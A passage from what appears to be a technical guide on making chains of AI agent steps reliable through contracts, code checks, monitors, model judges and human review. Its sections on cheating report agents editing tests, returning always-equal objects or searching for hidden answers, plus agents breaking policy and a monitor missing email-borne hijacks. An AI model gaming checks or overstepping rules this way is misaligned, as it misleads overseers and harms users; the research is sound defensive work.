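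The checks tended to test a reply's form but not its meaning. STORM, which writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects it only if the reply begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" counts as approval. An optional safety check in Gemini CLI asks a model whether an action complies with a policy, and the program allows the action if the reply is empty or unreadable.

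The researchers checked which gaps could lead to harmful behavior. Of 1,697 gaps, 290 were technically exploitable, and in 114 of those the missing constraint would have stopped or limited the harm. These 114 came from 60 distinct weaknesses, and the researchers triggered 38 of the weaknesses. Some needed no attacker. For example, in all five test runs, a system called JARVIS chose a tool that wasn't on the list it had to choose from. Small code changes that enforced the missing constraint stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases, and in 23 of them there was no known way around the fix.

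The study measured security, so it excluded gaps that could only crash a run or lower the quality of its result. It would probably have excluded a wrong growth rate in a board report. The share of gaps that matter for reliability could therefore be well above 17%. The list of needed constraints also depends on judgment, and other analysts might have written a somewhat different one.

### Outputs that expire or must stay exact

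Some outputs can only be used under conditions that the designer didn't choose. Suppose the Lyon office shares its sales file through a signed web link that works for 15 minutes, and only if every character is intact. An agent that works on Madrid's file for 20 minutes first, or drops a character when copying the link, can't download Lyon's file.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRACTBENCH*, built 33 tasks around such conditions, using signed links, expiring login tokens and limits on how often a program may send requests. If a tool issues an output o at time t with a lifetime of τ, an agent that uses a copy o′ at time t′ satisfies the contract when

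t ≤ t′ < t + τ and o′ = o

The two conditions are independent. Requesting a new link solves expiry, but it doesn't help an agent that garbles every link it copies.

The researchers tested 38 models, three times on each task, with a simulated clock and automatic checks. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 29% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52% |
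| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% |

Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. The tasks were also unusually demanding, since 24 of the 33 combined a deadline with a need for exact copying, so the figures don't predict how often an ordinary chain will fail. But GPT-5.1 did much worse than its predecessor, mainly at passing on exact values, which shows that a newer model can break a handoff that used to work.

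Explaining the mistake to the model didn't clearly help. Wang, He and colleagues reran 42 of GPT-5.1's failures. Eight succeeded with a correct hint about what had gone wrong, six with no hint and five with a wrong hint. They describe the hints as an actionable signal, but a difference of two or three runs could easily be chance.

A designer can often avoid the problem by having the harness, rather than the model, handle the exact value. The harness stores the link and gives the agent a short name for it, such as "lyon_file". When the agent asks to download lyon_file, the harness checks whether the link has expired, requests a new one if it has, and inserts the link. The agent therefore can't miscopy it.

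### What a contract for the draft can cover

The harness can check step 4's guarantee completely by recalculating every percentage, but then it might as well calculate them in the first place and leave the model out. Complete checks are more useful where checking is much easier than doing the step, as with finding the duplicates in a file or fixing a bug that a test reproduces.

Nobody can write down a complete guarantee for step 5. Let W be the set of reports that the company would be happy to send, and C the set that the contract accepts. The designer can't define W, but can list conditions that every good report meets, so that

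W ⊆ C

Any report outside C is certainly wrong, while one inside C may still be wrong. A contract of this sort is a *partial specification*.

| Clause in step 5's guarantee | What a check can establish |
|---|---|
| The office totals in the report add up to the company total | Whether the clause holds |
| Every figure appears in the output of step 3 or 4 | That no figure is invented, but not that it belongs to the right office |
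| Every statement about sales cites the figure behind it | That a source exists, but not that it supports the statement |
| "Grew", "fell" and "flat" match the sign of the change cited | That the direction is right, but not the explanation |
| The report gives a fair picture of the quarter | Nothing, until someone says what would be unfair |

The remaining clauses follow the procedure used for step 4. Step 5 may not change the totals or percentages, and the report must give the date of the sales data. If a figure is missing, step 5 marks the report unfinished and names the figure, and step 6 sends nothing.

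The designer can also prevent some errors instead of checking for them. The model could write a placeholder such as "company_growth" wherever a number belongs, and the harness could fill in the value from step 4. The model then can't mistype a number, although it can still put the wrong placeholder in a sentence.

Fairness is harder, because a draft that correctly calls sales flat meets every clause a program can check, even if it never mentions that Chicago sold 10% more in dollars. A board deciding whether to expand in Chicago would want to know this. The designer could add a clause requiring the report to give an office's growth in both its own currency and euros if the two differ by more than five percentage points. This would rule out one unfair report, though it wouldn't define fairness. With the new clause, step 5 would need Chicago's totals in dollars, so steps 2 and 3 would have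 to pass them on, and step 4 would have to calculate another percentage.

### Contracts that accept too much or too little

A contract is too weak if C includes outputs outside W, and too strict if C leaves out some outputs in W. Studies of computer programs show that language models make both mistakes when they write contracts.

In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) asked five models to write postconditions for 420 functions from real Python and Java projects. They counted a set of postconditions as correct if it never rejected the working function during its tests. It was complete if it also rejected every deliberately broken version of the function, a demanding standard given that functions had about 24 broken versions on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's postconditions were correct 63% of the time but complete only 21%. GPT-5's were correct 48% of the time and complete 26%.

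In a sample of correct but incomplete postconditions, 78% of the misses came from weak limits on the function's result, such as checking only its type or a rough range. The equivalent for step 4 would be "every change is a number between −100 and 1,000", which the false 3.3% meets. In a sample of incorrect postconditions, 34% required behavior that neither the code nor its documentation supported, so they would have rejected good work. Another 54% misused the specification language, which matters less for a contract in plain English.

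A contract can be too strict about inputs and too weak about outputs. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. A model's contract for it excluded valid inputs such as "+", and required only that a lowercase letter become *some* capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would have been allowed. A program verifier accepted this contract because the function satisfied it.

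Verifiers accepted 14,936 contracts in the study, most written by language models and the rest by two older tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition. In a test, only 35.6% both accepted at least three-quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones.

The study's method also works for agent steps. The designer collects correct results for step 4 from past quarters, then spoils copies of them by swapping two offices, reversing a sign or dividing by the wrong quarter's total. A good contract accepts all the originals and rejects all the spoiled copies. The designer tests the assumption in the same way, using valid and invalid inputs. The results show which clause to change, and whether to tighten or loosen it.

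Scores of this kind helped AI agents write better contracts. With them, the share of Codex's contracts that met the three-quarters standard rose from 60% to 75% on one set of functions and from 25% to 41% on another. Claude Code and an agent the researchers built gained less, and both produced fewer contracts that the verifier accepted. The scores matched two human experts' judgments of whether a contract was adequate in only 67 of 100 cases.

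People also write flawed checks. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, after trying to remove tasks that were impossible to complete. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI reported that some of the benchmark's tests were still too narrow or too wide, and recommended another benchmark.

### Contracts that repeat the step's mistake

Suppose the same model converts the currencies and writes the contract for that step. If it misreads the company's rule as "use the rate at the start of the quarter", the contract will require the wrong rate and the step will use it. The check will then pass the incorrect result, and it would reject a conversion that used the right rate.

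A contract inferred from a step's past outputs has the same weakness. Daikon, one of the older tools that Misu and colleagues tested, infers a program's contract from runs of the program. For a function that returns a number's absolute value, it typically inferred that if the input was one of three observed values, the result would be one of the three observed outputs. From the faulty run of step 2, such a tool might infer a contract that treats the June rate as correct.

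Weng and colleagues avoided part of this problem by hiding the code from the agent that listed the needed constraints. They argue that an analyst who reads the code first tends to leave out whatever the code leaves out. In a chain, the equivalent is to write the contract from the goal and the next step's needs before looking at what the step produces. A fresh context may not be enough, however, because two copies of one model can misread a rule in the same way. Neither *PostcondBench* nor *Spec-Harness* measured how often that happens. For a rule as important as which date's exchange rate to use, it is safer to copy the company's wording into the contract and have a person confirm it.

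### Outputs that meet the contract but not its purpose

An agent can also satisfy a contract without doing the work. In 5.6% of the contracts that verifiers accepted in Misu and colleagues' study, the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe, usually the function body, so the accepted contract applied to a different program.

Some agents in *ImpossibleBench* passed their contradictory tests by editing them, despite an instruction not to. Others recognized a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or returned an object that compares as equal to anything. In the sales report, an agent that must cite a source for every statement could cite the nearest figure, whether or not it supports the statement.

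Stricter instructions reduce cheating, but not reliably. On short programming problems, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. On larger software projects, a similar change only cut it from 66% to 54%. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity challenges. A detailed ban with a warning of automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under it. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, telling that model not to cheat lowered its cheating rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20.0%.

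Limiting access to the tests worked better. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary problems. Making the tests read-only restored the agents' performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but it didn't prevent the other ways of cheating.

Even an honest agent can pass every check and still miss the purpose of the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write large programs, such as databases and an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the same features. A database might pass separate tests for joining tables and grouping rows, then fail a query that does both. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage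 points for every tenfold increase in program size.

The researchers call this gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent pursues the score instead of the goal. Some of the gap clearly was reward hacking. For example, a 2,900-line "compiler" merely looked up memorized test inputs. But an agent that tried to build a working database but couldn't make its parts fit together would also produce a gap. In both cases, the designer needs to hide some checks from the agent and have them test the combined result. For the sales report, the harness could recalculate the company's growth from the offices' original files and compare it with the figure in the finished draft.

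This behavior may be getting less common. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A month earlier, *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tested tried to find the answer to hard coding problems instead of working it out. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and others looked through the computer for hidden tests. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, so checking a model on easy problems may not reveal them.

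### Whether written work can have a contract

One objection to these contracts is that they suit programs, while agents mostly produce text. The quality of a report is a matter of judgment, so any list of clauses will leave out what matters most, and a report that passes the list may get less scrutiny than it needs.

In Weng and colleagues' study, 55% of the outputs were open-ended text or code. Fifteen of the 38 weaknesses were only partly fixed, some because a full fix required a judgment about meaning that code can't make. In *PostcondBench*, the gap between the correctness and completeness of postconditions was widest when models worked only from an English description, which is often all a designer has for an agent's step.

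A partial contract can block an error that someone has identified, even if it can't define good work. The clause on exchange-rate dates doesn't assess the quality of the draft, but it does stop the faulty run. The evidence for this narrow claim is strong, since enforcing the missing constraint stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases. Many such clauses also take little effort to enforce, like the 268 constraints that programs left to the prompt although code could have checked them.

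It is much less certain that blocking named errors makes the final result right more often. Weng and colleagues didn't compare how often whole tasks succeeded with and without the added constraints. The constraints would help little if the designer didn't foresee most of the errors that occur, so traces of failed runs are a better source of clauses than the designer's guesses.

Weng and colleagues' rule for admitting a constraint helps keep the list short. Each constraint must prevent a specific failure that could otherwise happen, reject no legitimate output, and add something the other constraints don't imply. "The third-quarter rate is dated 30 September" meets all three conditions. "The report is at least 500 words long" fails the second, because a good report may be short when sales are flat.

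## Choosing a check for each handoff

A clause such as "the third-quarter rate is dated 30 September" has no effect until something tests it. A *check* is any procedure that accepts or rejects a step's output before the next step uses it. A check can err by accepting a wrong output (a *missed error*) or rejecting a correct one (a *false alarm*).

Checks also differ in how much they depend on the model whose work they test. A model that rereads its own work starts from the same assumptions that led to the mistake, but those assumptions don't affect a program that counts rows. It makes sense to start with the checks that depend least on the model, since they also tend to use the fewest resources.

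### Formats, types and assertions

A *format check* confirms that an output has all its parts, and a *type check* confirms that each part is the right kind of value. After step 2 of the sales report, the harness can confirm that every row has an office, an invoice number, a quarter, a numerical amount and a valid date. These checks take milliseconds and catch empty replies, missing columns and the words "not available" where a number belongs. They miss the error in the faulty run because €11 million is a valid number.

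An *assertion* is a condition that code can check against the values. For step 2, the designer might assert that the output has as many rows as the input, and that every third-quarter row carries the rate of 30 September. These assertions would stop the faulty run if step 2 recorded the date accurately. Assertions take very little compute, but someone has to write them, and a careless one causes false alarms. For example, an assertion that no office's sales change by more than half would reject a correct report in the quarter after an office closes.

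### Asking the environment again

To catch a June rate that step 2 has labeled 30 September, the harness has to look up the September rate itself.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a customer who asks a shop's agent to refund a credit card purchase to a PayPal account. The agent's instructions included the shop's policy forbidding this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund anyway. The paper's system, Agent-C, checks the original payment method in the shop's records before allowing a refund.

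The same approach works after an action. A tool may report that it saved a file when it saved only half, and reading the file back would reveal this. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) enforces such a rule on agents that write files.

Some evidence suggests that feedback from the environment matters more than whether an agent notices its own mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In their reasoning, software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time, but they still solved 72% of the tasks because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. The researchers call this contrast directional because it rests on smaller samples than their main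 results, and the two kinds of task differ in more than their feedback.

Checking the environment again doesn't help if the agent has already changed the data being checked. After the agent in the simulated company renamed itself "Alex Turner", a directory search would have shown that Alex Turner existed and was online. The harness should therefore check a source the agent can't edit, or a copy from before the run. Each query also takes time, and the answer may change before the next step uses it.

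### Recomputing by another route

A program can also check a result by calculating it a second way, but some second calculations can't catch the error. If the harness converts Chicago's euros back into dollars at the rate in the file, it will get the original $11 million whatever that rate was, so the check will always pass. Calculating the company's growth from the growth of each office also misses the error. Chicago had a third of second-quarter sales and appears to have grown 10%, which gives 3.3%, the same wrong answer as before.

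Both routes start after the error has entered. A useful route would start earlier, from the offices' original files and a separately obtained exchange rate, and compare only the final totals. It would give 0% instead of 3.3%, but it would still miss an error in the original files, since both calculations use them.

At worst, recomputing doubles the work of the step, and a rough check can take much less. Dividing Chicago's total in dollars by its total in euros gives the average rate that step 2 used, and 1.00 is clearly wrong when the rate should be 1.10. If a model also does the second calculation, it may misread the company's rule in the same way, so ordinary code is better wherever it can do the job.

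### Results that come with a certificate

Some results are hard to find but easy to confirm. It takes a while to discover by hand that 8,051 is not prime, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The factors are a *certificate*, extra output that lets a simple program verify the result without trusting whoever produced it.

In the sales report, step 3 could return a list that pairs each row it deleted with the row it duplicates. A short program could then check that the two rows in each pair agree in every field, that each input row is either in the merged table or on the list, and that no two remaining rows have the same office, invoice number and line number. This would catch the error in the three-line €90,000 invoice, because the list would pair the €30,000 line with the €50,000 line. It would miss a sale that an office filed under two different invoice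 numbers. One pair of rows is enough to show that a duplicate exists, but there is no equally short way to show that none remains.

A formal proof can also be a certificate. In He and colleagues' system, SOTERIA, the agent writes a plan with all its branches before it calls any tool, and the verifier Dafny tries to prove that the plan obeys the rules. At each tool call, it has to prove

Σ ∧ g ⇒ P

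where Σ is everything known at that point in the plan, g is the condition for taking this branch, and P is the tool's precondition. It is much like the requirement that each guarantee imply the next assumption, applied to every path through the plan. Dafny also checks that the plan can't get stuck and that no path breaks a policy. One plan for canceling a flight reservation checked whether the customer had booked within 24 hours but not whether the customer had already flown part of the trip. The airline's policy requires both checks, so SOTERIA rejects the plan before the agent has touched the booking.

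Proving the plan wasn't enough to make agents follow the rules. On 50 airline tasks, verification reduced violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Some plans never fully passed, and an agent can depart from one that passed, so the harness must also monitor what the agent does.

### Monitoring a sequence of actions

A *monitor* is a program that follows a run and tests each new action against rules about the whole sequence. The rule "no email before approval" needs a monitor because an otherwise acceptable email is wrong if approval hasn't been given yet.

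*Temporal logic over finite traces* makes such rules exact. A *trace* is the list of actions in a run. For each action, a program decides whether basic statements, such as "this action sends an email", are true. Four operators describe the order in which statements φ and ψ are true.

| Formula | True at a given action if |
|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | there is a next action, and φ is true there |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ is true now or at some later action |
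| G φ ("always") | φ is true now and at every later action |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ is true now or at some later action, and φ is true at every action before that |

The rule about the email becomes

(¬email U approved) ∨ G ¬email

No email may go out before an approval, and if no approval ever comes, no email may go out at all. Temporal logic originally dealt with infinite traces, where there is always more time for something that must "eventually" happen. An agent's run ends, so any such requirement still unmet at that point has been violated.

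*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, published in September 2026, presents a monitor of this kind called ContrAgent. The designer writes a contract's assumption and guarantee as two formulas, and ContrAgent updates both after every action. It distinguishes a formula that is false so far but may still come true from one that no continuation of the run could satisfy.

| State of the contract | Verdict during the run | Verdict if the run ends here |
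|---|---|---|
| The assumption can no longer hold | Idle | Idle |
| The guarantee can no longer hold, though the assumption does | Fail | Fail |
| The agent still owes an action | Active | Fail |
| The assumption holds, and the agent owes nothing | Active | Active |

"Idle" means the contract no longer binds the agent. In practice, ContrAgent is stricter, since it can also withhold a tool result that violates an assumption. Its report then attributes the violation to the environment instead of the agent. Withholding the result doesn't undo whatever the tool did.

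Suppose the company wants its finance director to approve each sales report. The contract for step 6 assumes that no lookup returns an outdated address list. It guarantees that no email goes out before approval and that an email eventually follows every approval. The second guarantee is written G(approved → F email).

| Attempted action | Effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the address list, dated 1 October | The assumption holds so far | Active |
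| 2. Save the finished draft | None | Active |
| 3. Email the board | Nothing later could make up for an email sent before approval | Fail, so ContrAgent blocks the email |
| 4. Ask the finance director, who approves | The agent now owes an email | Active |
| 5. Email the board | The agent owes nothing | Active |

When ContrAgent blocks action 3, it removes the attempt from the trace and shows the agent which rule applied and what to do first. The agent can then continue. If the agent tried to finish after action 4, ContrAgent would remind it of the missing email, and the verdict would become Fail if the agent still didn't send it. If the address list in action 1 had been two years old, the verdict would have been Idle.

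Under this contract, the agent could still obtain approval, change a figure and then send the new version. ContrAgent can compare part of a call with a value it stored earlier, so the designer can prevent this by requiring the emailed file to be the approved one. But no rule about the order of actions will catch the June exchange rate, and the finance director may well approve the incorrect report.

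### How ContrAgent performed

The main experiment used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and health care. Each task has a written procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, attempted 40 tasks per field.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
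| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judges every call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The second model blocked nearly everything, including most of what it should have allowed. Putting the procedure in the prompt became less effective as the procedure got longer. With ten or more conditions, the agent completed 18% of permitted tasks. With a weaker model, the prompted agent blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent blocked 98%. A ContrAgent check typically took well under a millisecond, because it keeps only the part of each formula that remains to be satisfied and works without rereading the trace.

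ContrAgent's rules came from the same procedures that determined which tasks were forbidden, so this experiment shows how well it enforces rules that are already written. The rules caught only about 75% of 5,435 recorded runs that had violated a procedure, and almost all the misses came from gaps in the rules. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the paper's three authors also work.

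A monitor also checks only tool calls. In one test, researchers replayed recorded attempts to hijack an agent through text in an email or web page. On GPT-4o, ContrAgent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.7% to 11.1%. Across all the models, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no malicious call, for example because the harm was in the agent's written reply. In the sales report, ContrAgent could control who receives the email but could not check whether its sentences are true.

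A monitor's results can depend heavily on a single rule. ContrAgent scored recorded customer-service runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attempted each task four times. Claude reached the right outcome all four times on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the field, but there was no task on which it also followed every rule all four times. Most of the gap came from one rule, which forbade writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks on which Claude met both standards all four times rose from zero to between 19% and 59%. A designer who lets a monitor block actions should first replay old runs through it to find rules like this one.

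### Other ways to enforce rules

Agent-C checks a call earlier than ContrAgent does, while the model is still writing it. If a solver finds that the call could break a rule, the model rewrites the offending part. Developers of commercial models don't expose enough detail for this, so Agent-C has those models write the whole call again. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rose from 77.4% to 100%, and its task completion rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2%.

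He and colleagues tested SOTERIA, which combines verified plans with a monitor, against other systems on the same tasks. These included *AgentSpec* (2025), a language for writing rules that certain actions trigger, and NeMo Guardrails, in which a second model judges each action. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.6 completed a task without breaking a rule.

| System | Airline | Retail | Files and documents |
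|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 52% | 47% | 12% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 54% | 39% | 9% |
| AgentSpec | 56% | 38% | 9% |
| SOTERIA | 88% | 90% | 19% |

Blocking an action leaves the agent to work out what to do instead, and SOTERIA's plan shows it the remaining options. That probably explains much of the difference. SOTERIA also cost more on airline tasks, about $0.80 per task compared with $0.32 without enforcement.

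SOTERIA never broke a rule in these tests, but this was almost guaranteed because its monitor blocks actions using the same formulas the researchers used for scoring. They also corrected some formulas while auditing the results. If we ignore violations, Opus completed 30% of the file and document tasks without enforcement and only 19% with SOTERIA. Writing the rules took a few hours for each set of tasks.

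### How well models judge steps

Code can't decide whether a claim such as "sales were flat, despite a strong quarter in Chicago" follows from the figures. A second model can attempt this check, and in principle an independent judge could have detected the error in 74% of the failures that Wang and colleagues traced.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do this. Human experts labeled 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. If a step was wrong, every later step that depended on it also counted as wrong until the agent corrected the mistake. Two experts labeled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps.

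Gemini 3 Flash with thinking on was the best of the 20 models tested as judges. It labeled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. The models' accuracy on this second task fell by 10.8 to 21.7 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs, a larger drop than for labeling individual steps. Even the best judges tended to label steps correct, so they would miss errors when used as a check.

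Rahman and colleagues' test was harder. Their runs were mostly longer, and they measured first-error accuracy only on failed runs, so a judge earned no credit for recognizing an error-free run. The best of six judges found the exact step of the first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake about half the time. On science tasks, which averaged only ten steps, the best judge found the exact step in 63.2% of failed runs.

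The judges did better when they only had to decide whether a run contained an error, but the headline scores overstate the improvement. The false-alarm rates in the next table follow from the precision and recall that Rahman and colleagues report.

| Judge and task | Failed runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, software | 82% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 32% | 17% |
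| GPT-5.5, computer use | 98% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 92% | 51% |

The paper describes detection on computer-use tasks as far more reliable, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 88%. But a judge that flagged every run as a failure would have scored 86%, because three-quarters of the runs had failed.

Specialized methods do somewhat better at locating errors. *FALAT* (2026), which traces failures through the dependencies between steps, found the exact step in 46.0% of runs from automatically generated systems and 29.1% of runs from hand-built ones. Claude Sonnet 4, when just asked to find the step, found it in 38.8% and 18.9%, respectively. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on their human labels. Scout chose among several attempts at each task in a benchmark of command-line work, and 90.2% of its choices were correct, compared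 with 84.3% for the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Stronger models have come out since these tests, and a judge at a handoff only has to check one output against one contract, which is easier than searching a whole run for its first mistake. Designers can measure their own judge on the correct and deliberately spoiled outputs they used to test the contract.

### What to show the judge

Suppose step 2 reports "All amounts converted at the quarter's closing rate" whether it used the June rate or the September one. A judge that sees only this sentence gets the same text in both cases, so it can't accept the right result more often than the wrong one, however capable it is. The reviewer that approved the false Boeing figure had the same problem.

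Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured the effect with seven models as judges. They took verdicts that a judge had got right with the full record of a run, then hid part of the record and asked again. Judges lost about 31% of their correct verdicts when they saw one summary action in place of a series of operations, or only the result of delegated work. They lost 20% when older history was removed.

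Giving back the hidden records restored 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a smaller test with two models, the researchers varied what the judge received after it failed.

| What the judge received | Lost verdicts recovered |
|---|---|
| The same reduced record again | 23% to 33% |
| The names of the hidden actions and tools, in order | 34% to 54% |
| The exact hidden record | 74% to 83% |

Simply asking the judges again recovered up to a third of the loss, so part of it probably came from their inconsistency. Most of the rest came from missing evidence, and a list of the tools an agent used is a poor substitute for what the tools returned.

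The judge's instructions affected how it failed. When the researchers hid operations behind a summary action, judges that answered directly turned 16% of their correct verdicts into wrong ones and almost never declined to answer. Judges that first had to identify their evidence gave fewer wrong verdicts (11%) but returned no usable verdict in another 24% of cases. The second kind of judge is better for a handoff, because the harness can fetch the missing record when the judge reports "not enough evidence".

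For step 2, the judge should therefore receive the company's rule in its original wording, the offices' files, the exchange-rate table the agent retrieved, and the converted file. It should answer one question per clause of the rule and cite the row or tool result behind each answer, with "can't tell" as an allowed answer. The judge doesn't need the agent's own account of its work, which adds no evidence and may bias the verdict. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites earlier research in which model judges struggled to catch false claims that a task was complete.

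### Whether a model can check itself

The easiest check is to ask the same model to review its own answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse. For a while, many researchers treated this finding as settled.

Results for later models are more mixed. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) studied a blind spot in which a model corrects an error in someone else's text but not the same error in its own. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Other models often failed to start corrections they were able to make. With thinking off, Qwen3-14B averaged 12% accuracy. Adding "Wait" to its answer raised this to 87%, slightly above the 84% it reached with thinking on. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed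 Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found that a range of open-weight models, including models without special training for long reasoning, corrected errors planted in their reasoning.

Models sometimes correct an error without showing the correction in their written reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the R1 models correctly answered 55% to 78% of school-level math problems even though a planted error remained in their written reasoning. A check that reads the reasoning could reject these right answers. A harness that passes the reasoning to the next step could also pass on the error, even though the answer is right.

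These experiments contradict the 2023 finding less directly than they seem to, because the errors were mostly slips that experimenters had planted in mathematical reasoning, where the surrounding text often contains enough to expose them. An agent that has misread the company's rule sees nothing that looks wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that agents caught their own first mistake in only about one run in seven when there was no visible sign of trouble.

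Thinking longer about the same evidence can even make a judge less accurate. Sheshanarayana and Goli had some judges audit their own first verdict without new evidence. When operations were hidden from the record, these judges lost about half of their correct verdicts, mostly by returning no usable verdict, compared with about a sixth for judges that answered directly. In several cases, the audit reduced accuracy even when judges had the full record.

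Self-checking is worth using to catch slips, such as a swapped digit or a forgotten office, before an output reaches the other checks. The prompt's wording matters because a model may "correct" an answer that was right. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) prompts its critic to report only specific mistakes, without assuming the answer is right or wrong and without writing a new one. If another check has already located an error, the harness should pass on the location, since earlier research reviewed in *AhaPro* (2026) found that this helps models correct the error.

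### When to ask a person

A person doesn't share the model's blind spots and can judge things nobody has written down, such as whether the report is fair to Chicago. But people are slow and expensive. The experts who labeled the Who&When failures needed about 27 minutes per run.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes letting low-risk actions proceed automatically, blocking unacceptable ones, and sending uncertain or moderately risky ones to a person. This reserves people's attention for the cases that need it, but it relies on the software to identify those cases.

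Human reviewers need evidence as much as a model judge does. A finance director who receives a polished report and an "Approve" button has no more evidence than the reviewer of the Boeing analysis had. A better request would show the two exchange rates with their dates and the company's rule, and ask, "Are these the right rates for this report?" The director could answer in a minute, and a "no" would stop the faulty run.

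### Matching guarantees to checks

| What the step guarantees | Example from the sales report | Suitable check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain form | Every row has an amount and a date | Format and type check | A wrong number in the right form |
| A relation between recorded values | Third-quarter rows carry the rate of 30 September | Assertion in code | A June rate with a September label |
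| Agreement with an outside fact | The rate matches the published one | Asking the environment again | An error in the source, or a source that the agent has changed |
| A calculated result | Company sales grew by 0% | Recomputing from the original files | An error in those files |
| A result that is easier to confirm than to find | Every deleted row was a duplicate | Certificate | Anything the certificate doesn't cover, such as one sale under two invoice numbers |
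| An order or number of actions | No email before approval | Monitor | A wrong report that someone approved |
| The meaning of a text | Every statement follows from the figures | Separate model with the full records | Errors that the judge overlooks or shares |
| No careless slips | The draft mentions all three offices | The same model, asked to look again | A false belief behind the draft |
| A judgment nobody has turned into a rule | The report is fair to each office | A person with the evidence | Whatever the person has no time to examine |

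## Calculating what imperfect checks buy and where to place them

Every step in a chain sometimes breaks its guarantee, and every check sometimes accepts a wrong output. To decide which checks are worth running, a designer needs to know how reliable the chain is and how much more reliable each check makes it.

### Adding up guarantees that usually hold

Suppose a chain has 30 steps, and each one satisfies its contract in 99% of runs. The fraction of runs in which all 30 do so depends on whether the steps fail in the same runs.

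In the worst case, no two failures ever do. Each step then spoils a different 1% of the runs, or 30% in total, and 70% of runs succeed. The result can't be worse than this, because the share of runs with at least one failure is never larger than the sum of the steps' failure rates. If Fᵢ means that step i breaks its contract, then

P(F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ)

This inequality, called the *union bound*, holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, of runs succeed. At best, 99% succeed, because a chain can't succeed more often than its least reliable step. This happens when all the failures fall in the same 1% of runs, perhaps because one office's files confuse the model at every step.

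| Steps at 99% each | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94.0% | 94.1% | 99% |
| 30 | 70% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 99% |

For a short chain, the worst-case chance of an error is only slightly higher than if the steps failed independently, so a designer who doesn't know how the failures are related can safely use the union bound. Because the bound adds up the steps' error rates, it also works as an error budget. If the company accepts a 3% chance of a wrong report, it can allow 2% for currency conversion and 0.2% for each of the other five steps.

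The table also shows that a chain benefits when its steps fail together. But shared weaknesses are harmful when a step and its check have the same blind spot or a retry repeats the original mistake.

### Rates that change with the input

Even the 70% figure depends on each step being 99% reliable on the inputs it receives inside the chain, which may differ from the inputs it was tested on.

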